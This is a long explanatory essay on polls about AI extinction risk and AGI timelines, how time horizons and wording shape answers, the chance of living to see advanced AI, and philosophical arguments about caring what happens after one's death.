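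If the chance is the same each year, the median answer of 15% works out to about 0.2% a year. Hubinger's figure of over 10% within a decade works out to more than 1% a year, at least five times as high. Comparing only the 15% and the 10% could make the typical American in 2023 seem more pessimistic than Hubinger was in 2026.

Respondents probably don't do this arithmetic. In YouGov's poll, about 30% rated the end of humanity within 1,000 years as less than somewhat likely. Someone who thinks every year is equally dangerous would have to put the chance below 0.7% per decade for it to stay below 50% over that period. Some people may be that optimistic, or expect the danger to pass. Others may have given a similar answer for every time span without working out what one answer implied for the next.

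*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) provides further evidence that people don't calculate their forecasts. It reports a survey about when AI systems will have experiences of their own. The public's median estimate was 5% for 2024, 30% by 2034 and 60% by 2100, so estimates rise with the horizon even when people aren't judging a danger. When the survey instead gave people a probability and asked for the year, the median year for a 90% chance was 2075, which is hard to reconcile with a median of only 60% by 2100. The form of the question seems to have moved people's forecasts by decades.

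### Jobs and society over 10 and 20 years

Pollsters put dates on questions about jobs and society more often than on questions about extinction. No single poll includes two time horizons, but two polls from early 2026 come close to a fair comparison. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked 5,119 adults what impact AI would have on society over the next 20 years. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey that asked 1,330 adults about AI's impact on the United States over the next 10 years. Both surveys began on 17 February and had similar answer options.

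| Expected impact of AI | Pew, 20 years | Annenberg, 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 40% | 42% |
| Equally positive and negative | 31% | 32% |
| Positive | 16% | 17% |
| Not sure | 13% | 9% |

Doubling the time horizon made almost no difference. The small gap in negative answers is well within the margin of error, and "society" and "the U.S." are close enough in meaning to compare. Unlike extinction, a bad effect on society can fade or reverse, so the 20-year figure need not be higher. A person might expect ten hard years and then an improvement. Respondents may also have paid little attention to the number of years and just reported how they felt about AI.

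As in the ABC News and YouGov polls, people were less gloomy about themselves than about society. In the Pew survey, 31% expected a negative effect on their own lives over the 20 years. Among those under 30, 48% expected AI to be bad for society and 37% expected it to be bad for them. Among people aged 50 and over, the figures were 37% and 28%.

Polls about jobs have found more pessimism when the horizon is shorter, though the horizon may not be the cause. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 79% expected this over the next 10 years, up from 73% in 2025.

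The eight-point gap between Pew Research Center's 71% and Gallup's 79% is poor evidence about the effect of the horizon. Some people may expect job losses to come first and new kinds of work later, but the answer options could also explain the gap. Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, and 14% chose it. Among Pew's respondents who gave an opinion, 83% expected fewer jobs, slightly more than in Gallup's poll. The trends are more reliable because each pollster kept its horizon fixed, and both found that more people expected job losses in 2026 than before.

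Wording can matter even when the time horizon stays the same. In June and July, Annenberg asked what kind of impact AI would have on "employment and jobs" over 10 years, and 58% said negative, 21 points below Gallup's 10-year figure. Another 23% said the effects would be equally good and bad, and many of them may also have expected fewer jobs.

### Which harms seem near

Many people expect AI to cause some harms soon. In Annenberg's summer survey, 69% expected it to harm privacy and data security within 10 years, and 61% expected the same for children's safety online. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that nearly six in ten people in Britain agreed with Dario Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Some of them may have thought this possible without expecting it, since the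 prediction was about what AI could do.

Far fewer people, 9%, thought extinction was at least moderately likely within 10 years. The surveys were three years apart and had different answer options. A "negative effect" on privacy could also be slight, while extinction is the most extreme outcome. Still, a gap of about 50 points is too large for wording alone to explain. At least in 2023, most people expected AI to do other kinds of damage well before it caused extinction, if it ever did.

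People who answered that AI was "not at all likely" to wipe out humanity in the next 10 years did not necessarily expect it to happen later. Someone who thinks it will never happen and someone who expects it in 2090 would both give that answer, and they would both give it to the 50-year question too.

In a Fox News poll of 1,004 registered voters from around the start of March 2026, 53% said AI would change the way we live "a lot" in the next few years, up from 43% in 2023. Fifty-two percent were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. Fox's questions supplied the phrases "the next few years" and "eventually", so the answers don't show that the public expects change soon and a takeover much later. The two percentages also can't be compared, because the first measures how much change people expect, whether good or bad, and the second measures concern.

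To learn which harms people expect soon and which they expect much later, a pollster would need to give everyone the same list and ask when, if ever, they expect each one. The answers would distinguish people who expect a harm in 60 years from people who never expect it, which a question about a single deadline can't do.

### Does a nearer danger cause more concern?

All of these dated questions about extinction measure what people think will happen or which causes come to mind, so they don't show that people feel more concerned when they think about a closer date. Testing that would require asking one group how concerned they are about extinction within 10 years and a similar group about extinction within 50 years.

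YouGov's 2023 poll comes closest to answering this question. After asking about the four horizons, it asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race from any cause, without giving a date. Forty-three percent were at least somewhat concerned. Only 18% thought it at least somewhat likely within a decade, so at least 25% were concerned without thinking it likely that soon. Some may have been thinking of later centuries, while others may have been unsure about the next decade or concerned because the outcome would be so terrible.

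Expecting extinction soon may still add to concern. In that poll, 30% of adults under 30 thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within a decade, compared with 13% of people aged 65 and over. The younger group was also more likely to be concerned about it (62% against 29%). The difference in expectations narrowed at longer horizons. This pattern fits the idea that people are more concerned about a danger they think is near, but the two age groups differ in many other ways, and concern could also make a danger feel closer.

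The age gap in concern about AI was just as wide in 2023, when 60% of adults under 30 and 30% of those aged 65 and over were concerned about AI ending humanity, but it had nearly disappeared by April 2026. Older people may now think the danger is closer, or they may just have heard more about it. Repeating the 10-year and 50-year questions could help settle this, because older people's 10-year figure should have risen if they now think the danger is closer.

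Concern about work seems to grow when people look further ahead. In an August 2025 YouGov survey, 22% of Americans with jobs were very or fairly worried about AI's impact on their current job, while 35% of those who hadn't retired were worried about its impact on their future career. The second group included students and unemployed people, who may have more reason to worry about finding work, and this could explain some of the difference. A career also lasts longer than most jobs, so there is more time for something to go wrong.

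People may therefore worry more about longer periods because a disaster is more likely to happen in a longer period. If Daniel is more worried about the next 50 years than the next 10, he may just be responding to the larger total risk. To find out whether distance itself makes people worry less, researchers would have to keep the probability the same and change only the date. They could tell one group that a disaster has a 10% chance of happening in the 2030s, tell another that it has a 10% chance of happening in the 2070s, and compare how worried the groups are.

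Rethink Priorities' April survey also found that everyday worry about AI was less strongly associated with belief in extinction within 50 years than with expecting AI to do more harm than good in general. Rethink Priorities suggests that job losses and similar harms are easier to imagine than extinction, even for people who think extinction could happen. But "more harm than good" covers every kind of harm, including extinction, which alone could explain the stronger link.

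Our World in Data tracks a long-running YouGov survey question that asks working Americans how worried they are that their work could be automated within their lifetime. How far ahead that asks them to look depends on their age: it may mean the next 60 years for a 25-year-old and the next 20 for a 65-year-old. Two workers who agree about when AI will be able to do their jobs can therefore give different answers, because only one expects to be alive when it happens.

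## Why do some people think they will not live to see advanced AI?

Age likewise affects a person's chance of living to see AGI. If it arrives in 2060, most of today's 25-year-olds will still be alive, but almost none of today's 80-year-olds will.

No published poll appears to ask people whether they expect to see AGI in their lifetime. YouGov's question about automation comes closest, but a translator could be sure that AI will take over her type of work within her lifetime and still think AGI is centuries away. YouGov also asks Americans twice a year whether robots will ever be more intelligent than humans. Our World in Data's *Robot intelligence survey* (2026) lists the answer options, which include "never" but no dates, so someone who expects it in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2200 would give the same answer.

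We therefore have to infer the belief from the dates people give for advanced AI, and these vary enormously.

### The dates people give

Several surveys suggest that the public expects advanced AI soon. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports a 2018 survey in which 2,000 Americans estimated the chance that machines would become better than the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks. The median answer was 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. AI researchers had recently estimated a 50% chance by 2061. People with degrees in computer science or engineering gave only a slightly lower median estimate for 2028 than everyone else, at 50%.

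By 2023 people expected advanced AI even sooner. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024), in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, asked 1,099 US adults how many years away various kinds of AI were. The median answer, excluding people who said "never", was two years for AGI and five for superintelligence. In a 2024 Public First poll, 55% of Americans expected AI to reach a human level of intelligence by the end of the 2030s. In autumn 2025, 49% expected "expert-level" AI within two years and the same share expected "superhuman" AI within five, according to Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

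By contrast, most respondents in other surveys did not expect AI to match or surpass humans. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports that only 28% of 1,026 Swedish adults surveyed between June and October 2024 thought AI would ever lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans. In the October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll, 61% of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence, according to Android Central.

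In the Swedish paper, only 5% of respondents chose "more than 20 years" for when AGI would arrive, about a fifth of those who expected it at all. Nearly half of those who expected it thought it would come within 10 years, and the median was 11 to 15 years. These results don't support the paper's abstract, which says that people projected AGI "beyond 20 years". The Swedes disagreed with the Americans mainly about whether AGI would ever arrive.

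### How definitions produce the conflict

"All types of jobs" is a very high bar. It includes nursing, plumbing and leading a church service, and anyone who thinks a robot will never do one of these as well as a human should answer no. More of the same respondents, 34%, expected superintelligent machines beyond human control. This makes sense if they imagined a machine that could outwit everyone but still be bad at nursing, rather than thinking of superintelligence as a later stage of the same progress.

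Specialists' answers change with the wording too. Fors Connolly and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, who gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every *task* by 2047. For fully automating every *occupation*, the date was 2116. The dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

Anthis and colleagues had the opposite problem because they did not define AGI. Their respondents' median estimate was two years for AGI and five years for "human-level" AI, although researchers often use the two terms for much the same thing. Many respondents had probably never heard the term AGI and were guessing. Respondents could also answer that AGI already existed, which pulls the median down.

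The two American polls from autumn 2025 took place within a month of each other, so a change in opinion is unlikely to explain the difference between them. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, commissioned one of them from Bryson Gillette, whose report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), reproduces the descriptions that respondents read. These listed what each kind of AI could do and named companies trying to build it. The description of superhuman AI added that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. People who have just read this are likely to give earlier dates, and very few respondents said that either kind of AI would never exist.

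The Yahoo/YouGov poll, by contrast, combined two claims in one statement, that AI will continue to improve and that it will never surpass human intelligence. Almost everyone can agree with the first, which may have made the second easier to accept. "Human intelligence" could also mean wisdom or feeling as well as problem-solving. In the same poll, 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, so at least 14% must have thought this and also agreed that AI would never be smarter than us. They may have had in mind an unintelligent machine with access to weapons, or they may not have compared their answers.

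So we can't tell from any of these figures when the public expects advanced AI. About half of Americans choose a date within a few years when they are given a concrete description and a list of dates, but a majority find it plausible that machines will never surpass people when they are given that statement.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasters also disagree, partly because they define AGI differently. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses "minimal AGI" to mean an AI that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can. His latest forecast, reported on 25 November 2026, gave it a 65% chance of arriving before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*). Demis Hassabis uses a stricter definition, and has suggested testing whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. In October 2026, he was reported to be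 "updating nearer and nearer" (The Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon'*).

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a stricter definition. The AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute also asked its panel when most members would *agree* that such an AI existed, which could be later than when it first existed. The panel includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting events.

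The forecasting platform Metaculus combines the estimates of nearly 2,000 people, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* summarises its results.

| Forecast | What has to exist | When |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | More than 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
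| Metaculus, February 2026 | General AI that meets four conditions | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms top professionals at non-physical work | 80% before 2100; if so, median of 2047 |
| Experts, April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median of 2050 |

The experts' forecast gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, but only if it arrives this century. The median expert thinks that is 80% likely, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 40% (half of 80%) and doesn't reach 50% until later.

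Legg and Hassabis work for a company that is trying to build AGI, which gives them knowledge that outsiders lack but also a reason to sound optimistic about progress. However, people outside the AI companies also forecast short timelines. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts the median forecasts of 13 people, some of them independent researchers, on a scale that ends in 2046.

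In 2018 the public's timelines for advanced AI looked naively short next to experts', but experts' timelines have since moved much closer to the public's. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2061, and in a 2023 survey that date was 2047. The median forecast on Metaculus was 50 years away as recently as 2020. It has shortened since then, although it moved two years later in the year before February 2026.

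On at least one question, the public now expects slower progress than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030, and the median member of the public 2037.

### Four reasons for saying "not in my lifetime"

Suppose Ruth says that she won't live to see advanced AI. She may think it is many decades away or will never exist. She may accept the experts' dates but have a heart condition and doubt that she'll reach 70. Or she may expect a nuclear war to kill her or end AI research before anyone builds it.

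These are different beliefs, and different evidence would change them. An impressive new AI system might persuade Ruth that AGI is closer than she thought, but it wouldn't change how long she expects her heart to last. If AGI will never exist, there is no reason to worry about it, but if it is only far off, other people will have to live with it after she dies. Whether that should matter to Ruth is a separate question.

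In the Swedish survey, "never" was by far the most common of these beliefs that the researchers could measure. Seventy-two percent said AI would never do all jobs as well as humans, while 5% said it would take more than 20 years. For superintelligence beyond human control, the figures were 66% and 11%. Even among those who answered "more than 20 years", most people under 60 can expect to live that long. Few people in Sweden therefore seem to have believed, at least in 2024, that AGI would come but only after their own death.

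People can also say "never" for different reasons. Bryson Gillette found that 23% of Americans expected something to prevent superhuman AI from being developed, and the answers covered both limits to the technology and action by governments. Someone who expects governments to ban superintelligence may be sure that engineers could build it.

The evidence is mixed on whether older people think advanced AI is further away. Among Swedes who expected uncontrollable superintelligence, older people tended to give earlier dates, although the correlation was weak (−0.19). In the Bryson Gillette poll, 70% of Americans aged 55 and over expected companies to develop superhuman AI, compared with 64% of younger adults. But in a YouGov survey in Britain, 26% of people aged 55 and over thought robots would never reach human levels of intelligence, more than twice the share among the young. An older person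 who doubts that she will see AGI may therefore expect it at the same time as younger people do, but have fewer years left to live.

There is less evidence about people who expect a catastrophe to come first. In the August 2025 YouGov survey about likely causes of extinction, 55% of Americans chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. But YouGov didn't ask whether any of these would happen before advanced AI arrived.

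### The chance of living to see it

Some simple arithmetic shows how much each of the four reasons matters. Suppose advanced AI has the same chance of arriving every year, *h*, and a person has the same chance of dying every year, *m*. If both are small, the chance that one or the other happens this year is about *h* + *m*, and AI comes first in a share *h*/(*h* + *m*) of those cases. If neither happens, the person starts next year in exactly the same position. So the chance of living to see advanced AI is

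*h*/(*h* + *m*).

If *h*, the yearly chance of AGI arriving, is 2%, the formula gives a 38% chance that AGI arrives by 2050 and a 78% chance by 2100, which is close to the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert forecast. If *h* is 10%, there is a 50% chance that AGI arrives within about seven years, which is close to the Metaculus forecast.

In recent US life tables, the chance of dying within a year (*m*) is roughly 0.1% for a 25-year-old, 0.4% for a 50-year-old and 5% for an 80-year-old, averaged over men and women. If *h* is 2%, the 80-year-old's chance of seeing advanced AI is 2/(2 + 5), or 29%.

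The formula is very inaccurate for younger people because it assumes a constant risk of death, and theirs will rise as they age. At a constant 0.1% a year, the average 25-year-old would live for another thousand years. The table therefore also gives approximate chances based on the life tables, in which the risk of death rises with age.

| Age now | *h* = 2%, simple formula | *h* = 2%, rising risk of death | *h* = 10%, simple formula | *h* = 10%, rising risk of death |
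|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 95% | 65% | 99% | 98% |
| 50 | 83% | 45% | 96% | 90% |
| 80 | 29% | 16% | 67% | 53% |

If the experts are right, an 80-year-old who doesn't expect to live to see AGI is probably correct, a 50-year-old is slightly more likely than not to be correct, and a 25-year-old is probably mistaken. If Metaculus is right, all three will probably live to see it, though the 80-year-old's chance is only slightly better than even.

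Legg's forecast would change the estimated chance of living to see advanced AI most for the oldest people. An average 80-year-old has about a 95% chance of surviving until the start of 2028, little more than a year away. If Legg is right that there is a 65% chance of minimal AGI by then, that person has at least a 61% chance of living to see it.

Serious illness can matter more than age. A 50-year-old whose illness gives him a 30% chance of dying each year has a 2/(2 + 30), or 6%, chance of seeing advanced AI on the slower forecast and a 25% chance on the faster one. The simple formula is more reliable here because he is unlikely to live long enough for ageing to change his risk much.

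The calculation also assumes that advanced AI will arrive eventually, since even a small yearly chance adds up to near certainty over enough centuries. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that it never will would need to multiply the result by 0.8, which lowers the 25-year-old's chance on the faster forecast from 98% to 78%.

If *c* is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills the person or permanently stops AI development, the formula becomes *h*/(*h* + *m* + *c*). With an illustrative value of 1% for *c*, the 25-year-old's chance on the slower forecast falls from 65% to about 52%, after allowing for the rising risk of death with age. The 80-year-old's chance falls only from 16% to 15%, because she was already likely to die of something else first. Fear of nuclear war is therefore a much better reason for a young person than for an old one to doubt that she will see AGI.

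The assumption that *h* stays constant is harder to fix. At 2% a year, AGI has an even chance of arriving by about 2060. If it were certain to arrive in 2060, the median would be the same, but the 25-year-old would have about a 90% chance of seeing it and the 80-year-old would have almost no chance. The 80-year-old's 16% chance under a constant *h* comes entirely from the possibility that AGI arrives early, so people her age need to know how likely the early dates are, not just the median.

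*h* and *m* are also not independent. In the Swedish survey, 83% expected AI to bring major medical breakthroughs, most of them within 10 years. If they are right, people may live longer than today's life tables suggest and have more time in which to see AGI. AI could also shorten lives, if a system kills people before anyone agrees that it counts as AGI.

### Does psychology make AI seem remote?

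Many old people who believe they won't live to see AGI may well be right, so their belief needs no special explanation. The belief is more puzzling in a 25-year-old. Writers have suggested several psychological causes, but the evidence for nearly all of them comes from research on other topics.

**Psychological distance** is how remote something feels in time, place, likelihood or relation to oneself. The theory is that these kinds of remoteness tend to go together, so something that seems unlikely, or that seems to happen only to other people, may also feel far in the future. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* makes the related argument that people struggle to engage with dangers they can't connect to their own experience, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

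This explanation is an inference from general psychology. Polls find that people expect AI to affect society more than themselves, which fits the theory, but those polls didn't test whether the gap leads anyone to predict a later date for advanced AI. To test this, researchers could show one group a detailed description of AI doing their own job and another group an abstract definition, then ask both when they expect it. The Future of Life Institute's poll used detailed descriptions and respondents gave early dates, but everyone read the descriptions, so there was no comparison group.

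Many people may also not have thought much about it. In the Bryson Gillette poll, only about half of Americans had thought about AI's long-term effects with any frequency. For the rest, "not in my lifetime" could be a first reaction to an unfamiliar question.

**Exponential growth bias** is the tendency to underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps doubling. Suppose AI can complete software tasks that take a person an hour and a half, and that this length doubles every six months. After three years, or six doublings, it can complete tasks that take a person 96 hours. Someone who saw the length grow by an hour and a half in the first six months and expected the same increase every six months would predict ten and a half hours.

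*From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that this bias leads people to dismiss scenarios in which AI speeds up its own development. Psychologists have demonstrated the bias many times, even in highly educated people, but the paper infers its effect on beliefs about AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's results allow a rough check of whether the public underestimates exponential growth. In April 2026, the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time took a human expert about an hour and a half. The public, experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts for the end of the year, with medians of 3, 3.4 and 3.5 hours. But the public expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks seven years later than experts did. We would expect the forecasts to diverge over the longer term like this if the public underestimated exponential growth.

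But the bias can't be the whole explanation. The public's forecast for 2026 implied a gain of an hour and a half in about eight months. If progress continued at that constant pace, AI would reach eight hours in about 2029, but the public's median forecast was 2037. Many respondents must have expected progress to slow sharply, or answered each question without thinking about the other. The benchmark is also unfamiliar to most people, so some answers may have been guesses.

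**Avoiding thoughts of death** is the third proposed cause. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make us anxious, and we defend ourselves by dismissing the reminder or clinging more tightly to our existing beliefs. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* applies this theory to warnings about extinction, but the evidence it cites comes from research on mortality in other settings, such as conversations about cancer care. The paper also tested messages about AI, and those about extinction performed worst, but the test measured which messages could mobilise people, not when people expected AI to arrive.

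Terror management theory also fits this belief awkwardly. A person who says that AGI will come after she dies is bringing up her own death. If she wanted to avoid the subject, she could more easily say that AI is harmless or that the experts are exaggerating. The theory might therefore be better at explaining why people dismiss the danger of AI than why they expect AGI to come so late.

Finally, people may **remember failed predictions**. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Someone who is 80 today was 19 then and has heard many similar promises since. Discounting new forecasts for this reason isn't necessarily a bias, because past failures are evidence about how well people predict AI.

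No study appears to have tested whether these memories affect when people expect advanced AI to arrive. If they did, we might expect older people to give later dates, since they have seen more predictions fail. The British survey's results fit this pattern but the Swedish survey's don't, and neither included questions about what people remembered.

Some forecasts have also erred by expecting progress to be too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted a task length of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, which assumed that the length would take more than eight months to double. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the organisation that runs the benchmark added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. A person who remembers only the predictions that came true late or never will overestimate how long she has to wait.

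## Is it rational to worry about something that may happen after one's death?

Suppose Ruth, a 58-year-old bookkeeper, worries that AI may wipe out humanity around 2080, when she would be 112. Her brother tells her to forget it because she'll be dead by then.

His advice may sound callous, but an old and serious argument supports it. A recent argument also holds that people who expect to die before advanced AI arrives have reason to want it sooner, even at considerable risk to everyone. Both arguments depend on whether a person's interests end with her life.

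### The case for indifference

Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC, wanted to free people from the fear of death. Lucretius, a Roman poet, put his philosophy into verse more than two centuries later. An MIT course reprints the main passages from Epicurus and Lucretius, in *Reading for Lectures 1 and 5*. Epicurus was writing about a person's own death, but we can extend his reasoning to whatever happens afterwards:

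1. Something can be bad for Ruth only if it affects what she experiences.
2. After her death, Ruth will experience nothing.
3. So nothing that happens after her death can be bad for her.
4. It is irrational to worry about something that can't be bad for you.
5. So it is irrational for Ruth to worry about anything that happens after her death, including the end of humanity.

Ruth's worry is unpleasant now. Epicurus answers that if something causes no trouble when it arrives, it causes only "a groundless pain in the expectation".

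Lucretius himself applied the argument to catastrophes. He wrote that nothing can touch us once we are dead, "not if earth shall be mingled with sea, and sea with sky". He also thought we would feel nothing after death, just as the Romans of his generation, who had not yet been born, felt nothing when Carthage attacked Rome and the whole world seemed to shake.

The first three premises imply that if AI killed everyone in their sleep tonight, it would be bad for nobody, because nobody would experience anything. An Epicurean can accept this, but most people will conclude that one of the premises is false.

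### Harm without experience

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel rejected the first premise in his 1970 essay "Death". He imagined a man whose friends betray him and mock him behind his back but are polite to his face. The man never finds out. Nagel thought the betrayal harms him anyway. Finding out would upset him because the betrayal was already bad.

Nagel holds that death is bad because it deprives people of life they would otherwise have had. Most philosophers who think death can harm the person who dies now accept some version of this "deprivation" view, according to *Death's Distinctive Harm* (Blatti, 2012). The view explains why a painless extinction tonight would be terrible for the people alive now, but not why extinction in 2080 would be bad for Ruth, since she would already be dead and it would take no life from her.

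The betrayal example is more useful because it suggests that people have interests in things other than their own experiences. Suppose Ruth has a three-year-old grandson and wants him to live to old age. If AI kills him in 2080, when he is 57, something she hoped for all her later life will not happen, even though she never learns of it.

It is hard to say when a disaster in 2080 would harm Ruth. She no longer exists by then, and the disaster can't cause anything to happen in 2030, while she is alive. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) treats the timing of such harms as a main difficulty for anyone who disagrees with Epicurus. One answer is that she is worse off while she is alive, because her hopes depend on something that will fail. The disaster makes this true without causing anything earlier, much as an election in November can make it true that a photograph from September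 shows the next president.

Nagel also replied to the comparison with the time before birth. Ruth could live longer than she will, but she couldn't have been born a century earlier, because anyone born then would have been someone else. Her death therefore deprives her of years, but her date of birth doesn't.

That reply concerns only the length of Ruth's life. Lucretius's comparison proves less than it seems to about disasters outside her lifetime. Ruth doesn't worry about the 1918 flu pandemic, because nobody can prevent it now, but she can still think it was terrible for the people it killed. She can think the same about a disaster in 2080, which somebody may still be able to prevent.

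This is also the simplest reply to her brother. His argument needs the fourth premise, that it is irrational to worry about something that can't be bad for you, which is hard to believe. Parents buy life insurance because they care what happens to their children after they die, and nobody thinks they are confused. Epicurus himself left a will that provided for the children of his dead friend Metrodorus.

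So it can be rational for Ruth to care about what happens in 2080 even if she gains nothing from it. Whether worrying about it does any good is a separate question.

### The end of the world, thirty days later

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks we depend on future people much more than we realise. His *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) uses two thought experiments to argue this. He uses "afterlife" to mean other people continuing to live after we die.

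In the first scenario, you live a normal lifespan and die peacefully, but you know that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. This would upset most people partly because it would kill their children and friends. The second scenario removes that reason, because nobody dies early. Everyone on Earth has become infertile, so humanity will disappear when the youngest people alive die.

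Scheffler predicts that either discovery would bring widespread "apathy, anomie, and despair". Some projects would lose their point, such as research on a cancer cure that is still decades away. Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* lists others that he thinks would suffer, including political activism, protecting the environment and having children. He suspects even art, philosophy and the pleasures of food and sex might matter less.

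We all know that we will die, and we still care about our work and our hobbies. Scheffler thinks we would care much less about them if we learned that nobody would come after us. He concludes that, in this one respect, the survival of strangers matters more to us than our own. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare explains part of the reason with an image of Scheffler's, in which the world after our death is more like a party we had to leave early than a gathering of strangers.

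If Scheffler is right, Ruth's brother has also overlooked that Ruth may find things in her own life, such as keeping accounts for a hospital or singing in a choir, worthwhile partly because the hospital and the music will outlast her.

But the argument relies on a prediction about how people would react, which Scheffler didn't test. John Danaher, writing for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, sympathises with the prediction but points out that some people might be indifferent. The voters who told The Argument that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct don't seem to have despaired, though they may have had a distant date in mind or only half believed their answer.

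Others doubt that people would be justified in despairing, even if they did. In a commentary published with the lectures, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argues that many things, such as friendship, music and relief from pain, are worth having for their own sake and would still be good in a world with no future.

Susan Wolf, another of the commentators, discusses Alvy Singer, the boy in the film *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding. We laugh at Alvy even though we know that humanity will end some day. Wolf asks why an end thirty days after our death should make everything else pointless if an end billions of years away doesn't make homework pointless. One possible answer is that our projects need a long future but not an endless one. A cancer researcher needs a few more decades, and a composer might hope for a few centuries. On this view, extinction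 in 2080 would undermine far more of what people do now than extinction in a billion years.

Gray (2017), in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling*, argues that value and meaning might survive both scenarios largely intact. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, accepts Scheffler's conclusion but not his reason for it. Scheffler holds that our lives get much of their meaning from contributing to humanity's future. Metz thinks our attachment to humanity matters instead, and we can be attached without contributing anything. Metz's view fits Ruth better, because very little of her bookkeeping will matter to anyone in 2080, but she can still care how things turn out, as someone might care about her hometown long after moving away.

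### Near, far and past

Lucretius's comparison assumes that a rational person treats the past and the future alike. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit showed how differently most of us treat them.

Suppose you wake up in hospital with no memory of yesterday. Either you had ten hours of agonising surgery then, or you will have one hour of it this afternoon, and the nurse goes to check which. Most people would hope they had already had the ten hours, because the pain would be over. Parfit called this tendency to care more about future pain than past pain a *bias towards the future*.

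A *bias towards the near* means caring more about something because it will happen sooner. Someone who puts off the dentist for a month, knowing that the treatment will then hurt more, has this bias. A person can have this bias without the bias towards the future, or the second without the first. For example, she might dread an operation in 2050 as much as one tomorrow and still be relieved once it is over.

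The bias towards the future could explain why we dread death but don't mind having missed the centuries before our birth. It wouldn't show that this attitude is rational. Parfit thought we might be happier without the bias, since as we got older we would have less to look forward to but more to look back on.

He also noticed that the bias is much weaker for other people's suffering. If you learned that your mother had spent her last months in pain in another country, knowing that the pain was over would be little comfort. Our concern for people we love seems to depend less on when the suffering happens than our concern for ourselves does. Ruth would mind her grandson's suffering even if it were in the past, so it would be odd if she stopped minding just because it would come after her death.

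The bias towards the near may be why a disaster in 2080 worries people less than one in 2030. Philosophers have usually called this bias irrational, arguing that when something happens makes no difference to how much it hurts. But there can be good reasons to give a distant disaster less weight.

### Discounting for uncertainty and for time

*Discounting* a future harm means counting it for less than the same harm today. One reason is that the harm may never happen. Another is simply that it is in the future. Economists call discounting for this second reason *pure time preference*, which is the bias towards the near expressed as a yearly percentage.

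Suppose an AI accident will kill 1,000 people in 50 years unless someone finds a way to prevent it, and there is a 1% chance each year that someone does. The chance that nobody will have found one after 50 years is 0.99^50, or about 60.5%, so the expected number of deaths is about 605. A person can use this lower number and still care about each victim as much as about someone who died today.

Now suppose the accident is certain, but Ruth discounts it by 3% a year for time alone. The 1,000 deaths count as 1,000/1.03^50, or 228. At the same rate, one death today counts as much as 369 deaths 200 years from now. It is hard to think of anything about the later victims that would justify giving their deaths so much less weight.

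People can also count the same doubt twice. If Ruth puts the chance of extinction by 2080 at 10%, she has already allowed for the possibility that someone prevents it, so the uncertainty of the future is no reason to lower the figure further.

A grandmother's own mortality adds to her uncertainty about the future, but it affects only things she would have to be alive to enjoy. She can reasonably give little weight to a pension payment due to her in 2080, but her grandson's life doesn't become less valuable because she won't be there.

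### If superintelligence could postpone death

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive. He considers only the interests of those people, which philosophers call a *person-affecting* perspective, whereas much of his earlier work on existential risk stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the future.

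Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die fairly soon if nothing changes. A superintelligence that did what we wanted might cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

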